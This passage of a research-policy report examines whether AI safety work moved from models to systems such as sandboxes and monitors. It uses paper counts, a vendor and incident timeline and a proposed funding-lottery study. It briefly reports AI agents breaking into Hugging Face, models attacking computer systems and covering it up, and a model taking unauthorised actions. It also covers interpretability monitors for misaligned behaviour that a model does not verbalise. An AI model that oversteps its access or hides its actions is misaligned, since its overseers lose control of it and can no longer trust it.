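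The topics within those percentages differ more. Of every thousand company papers, about 16 were on hallucinations and other errors, twice the universities' rate, but only about 5 were on misinformation, a third of the universities' rate. This is what we would expect if companies followed their commercial interests, because errors put customers off, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. But the company rates are based on only 24 papers about errors and 8 about misinformation.

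Research on either models or systems can also happen before or after release. A company can test a sandbox, which is part of the system, before release, and a study of whether a popular chatbot flatters its users examines the model after release.

Google and Microsoft are in the sample, but mostly as developers of models. Google DeepMind published a noticeable amount on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to Google's interest in selling secure cloud services. They don't test this against the simpler possibility that Google employs many security researchers.

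### A newer count

The most recent large count of safety papers comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 2,182 safety papers, none of which named Black communities. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers the conferences accepted.

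Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 percent of the safety papers. The categories closest to system-level work are safeguards (124 papers), multi-agent safety (19), monitoring (18) and control (2). Together they total 163 papers, or 7.5 percent. Some of the safeguards are probably changes to the model, which would make the system-level share smaller. Only 0.8 percent of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems.

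The focus of model-level research shifted. Interpretability fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers, while work on attacking and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. A vendor that sells scanners and filters might welcome this, but the 60 percent includes training models to behave better, which changes the model itself rather than adding controls around it. The early percentages also come from very few papers.

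Silva and Oduro's labels seem reasonably reliable. A second language model agreed with them 85 percent of the time about whether a paper had safety or ethics as a real goal. One author checked 131 disagreements between the models and found the original label right in 73 percent of them.

The choice of conferences matters more, because all ten are about machine learning, language processing or AI ethics. A researcher with a new kind of sandbox would probably send a paper to a computer security conference, and the data include none. The data also end in 2025, before OpenShell and the break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't show how researchers responded to either.

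### Counting the vendors

None of these counts includes Nvidia, Amazon and IBM as separate companies. The Research Almanac from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) does, but it doesn't divide its AI safety totals by topic.

| Company | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 326 |
| IBM | 241 |
| Amazon | 194 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 |
| Nvidia | 83 |

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists Bosch, which makes car parts and power tools, among the leading corporate publishers on autonomy, a field that includes self-driving vehicles. Many of Bosch's safety articles are therefore probably about cars, which suggests how broadly the Almanac defines AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about an earlier edition, calls the definition very broad. It also describes the figures as estimates, because a machine-learning model picks the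 articles and sometimes picks wrong ones.

American authors contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21 percent of the total according to ETO, so the total must be about 56,000. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Nvidia account for at most 844 articles, or 1.5 percent of that total. Even if all 844 had been about permissions and sandboxes, they couldn't have changed the balance of the field by themselves.

Researchers could do a proper count with existing methods by collecting every safety paper from these companies, the frontier labs and a group of universities from 2023 onwards, including papers from security conferences. Two readers would then label each paper by what it studies or changes: the model, the software around it, or people and organisations. They would not see the authors' names, since a reader who knows that a paper comes from Nvidia may expect it to be about systems. Gnewuch and colleagues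 have shown that acknowledgements can identify a paper's funders, so the count could also compare vendors' own papers with those they fund.

It would still miss a lot, because much of what vendors write about agents is in blog posts and product documentation. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that companies are moving from conference papers to easier ways of publishing. A count that includes blog posts can also miss some of them. Finke, in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, sorted the titles of posts and papers from three labs and found that safety's share of Anthropic's output was falling steadily. A commenter then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke hadn't searched.

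### Has anything else moved?

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. Most of these depend on what a model can help someone do, so testing for them is largely model-level work, and the new name is not a clear sign of a shift from models to systems. The government excluded bias from the institute's focus, and the minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

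Ten days later, the government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from" and that some risks might come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). So the institute moved from safety towards security in Lin and colleagues' sense, which concerns deliberate attack, but it continued to study models. People who treat the renaming as evidence that safety work moved from models to systems confuse the distinction between safety and security with the one between models and systems.

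Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work. It now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that look for misaligned behaviour a model doesn't put into words.

A monitor on a running model is part of the system around it, but these monitors read the model's internal activity, so building them takes model-level research and access to the model's weights. Nvidia could build one for an open-weight model but would need Anthropic's cooperation to build one for Claude. The team has moved from explaining models to monitoring them, which is different from moving to permissions and sandboxes.

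Lindsey gives two reasons for the change, and neither involves vendors. The first is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up what they did, so somebody has to investigate why. The second is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful as a warning. The first reason fits the explanation that events drove the change. The second is a change in the models themselves, which people would have noticed in tests even if no agent had escaped.

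Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's turn over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it could measure progress. This was months before OpenShell and the summer's break-ins, so neither can have caused it. Researchers also change direction when a method proves harder than they had hoped, and none of the three explanations for vendors' behaviour covers that.

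Spending figures point more clearly towards systems, though they don't cover spending on model safety. In August 2026 the market research company Gartner (2026) forecast that businesses would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, up 83 percent in a year, and $4.8 billion in 2027. In May Gartner (2026) had forecast total AI spending of $2.59 trillion for 2026, up 47 percent. On these figures, securing AI takes a small but rising share of AI spending, 11 cents of every $100 in 2026 compared with about 9 cents in 2025.

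Alignment has no matching figure, because labs fund it from their general research budgets and customers don't buy it separately. Security spending could therefore double without taking money or researchers away from alignment. Gartner's total is also a rough measure of spending on the products this report covers, since 48 percent of it is in a category called "other".

Evidence on what firms use is even weaker. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies, most of which asked practitioners about their work rather than observing it. The 26 workshop studies averaged 12 participants each. Studies like these can explain why a team ignores a fairness tool, but they can't show how many teams do. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well developers use guardrails. Figures such as Nvidia's count of more than 100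 organisations using its agent platform come from sellers, and there seems to be no independent survey to check them against.

### Products, incidents and policies in order

| Date | Vendors | Labs and incidents | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia releases NeMo Guardrails; Google introduces its Secure AI Framework | | Fifteen companies make voluntary promises to the White House |
| May 2024 | | DeepMind publishes its first frontier framework | Companies promise danger thresholds at the Seoul summit |
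| July 2024 | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others start the Coalition for Secure AI | | |
| February 2025 | Microsoft and Amazon publish frontier frameworks | | The UK renames its institute |
| April 2025 | Microsoft lists the ways agents fail | | |
| October 2025 | | Anthropic releases Petri, a free test of models' behaviour | |
| December 2025 | | DeepMind's interpretability team describes its new direction | |
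| January 2026 | | OpenClaw comes out and is soon leaking passwords | NIST asks how to secure agents |
| March 2026 | Nvidia previews OpenShell | | |
| June 2026 | Microsoft announces containers for agents on Windows | | |
| July 2026 | Nvidia launches the Open Secure AI Alliance | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Anthropic reports three incidents | |
| August 2026 | Alliance members propose SAFE | | The UK institute reports unauthorised actions by a Claude model |
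| September 2026 | Nvidia launches Sentry | OpenAI pauses its largest training runs | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| December 2026 | | Anthropic's interpretability team announces its new priorities | The White House and the six companies set deadlines for auditors |

Nvidia released OpenShell four months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have been a response to that. It could have been a response to OpenClaw, which had started leaking passwords two months earlier, in January. But two months is a short time to design a runtime, so Nvidia had probably started before OpenClaw came out. The release date doesn't show whether its engineers foresaw the problem or its managers foresaw the market, and either may be true.

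Sentry followed the break-in, as the events explanation predicts, but only by about two months, so the summer's incidents probably affected the announcement more than the design.

Expertise best explains the earliest entries. Google and Nvidia were publishing security frameworks and filters in 2023, when few businesses had agents to protect. Commercial interest better explains the entries from July 2026 on, when Nvidia started an alliance to defend open models in the same week that the White House was considering limits on some of them. Vendors quite possibly chose what to build based on their expertise, and when and how heavily to promote it based on their commercial interests.

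Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents involving its models to one failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the UK institute's case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it didn't need to escape. Anthropic probably wouldn't have published this diagnosis a month later if vendors had persuaded the labs that containment was the real issue.

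### Why the order of events can't settle the cause

A vendor that expects agents to cause trouble will release its product before the trouble starts. Anyone who reads the timeline may then wrongly conclude that the product drew attention to the trouble.

Improvements in agents could also have caused everything in the table. As agents started to work for hours without help, they became more attractive to customers and more likely to break out of a test environment. New products, break-ins and changes of research direction could all have resulted from this, even if none of them influenced the others.

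The events in the table are also never more than three months apart between January and September 2026, so any change in research that year will have both a product launch and an incident shortly before it. A paper that comes out in December may have begun as an idea in January, before most of the events that seem to have inspired it.

A better test would use a change in funding that reached some researchers and missed others for reasons unrelated to their plans. Suppose Amazon approves 200 proposals on AI security, discovers that it can afford only 100, and draws lots. Someone then counts how many of each group's safety papers are about systems, before and after the grants. The numbers here are invented:

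| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who got the money | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Researchers who didn't | 28% | 40% | +12 points |

The effect of the grants is 20 − 12 = 8 points. The other 12 would have happened anyway, because of the summer's incidents, better agents, or fashion. Someone who looked only at the funded researchers would credit Amazon with all 20.

This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the money. Assigning the money by lottery makes that likely. If the division was accidental, as when a company closes its programme in one country to save money, one would want to check that the groups had been changing at the same rate for several years beforehand. The method also underestimates a vendor's influence if the unfunded researchers copy the funded ones or use their free tools.

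It also needs roughly 1,100 papers in each of the four cells to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point effect at the usual standard of significance, and more if papers by the same researcher tend to be alike. Amazon's May 2026 announcement named 68 award winners. Even if each of them wrote ten papers a year, all on safety, they would produce only 680 a year, so a researcher would have to combine several years or several companies.

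Ahmed and Wahed did something similar with the sudden demand for computing after 2012, using other areas of computer science for comparison. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, if it goes through in 2027, could provide another chance to do this. Researchers could compare downloads of tools that study models with downloads of tools that restrain agents, before and after the sale, on both Hugging Face and a site that hasn't changed hands. The obvious choice is GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft.
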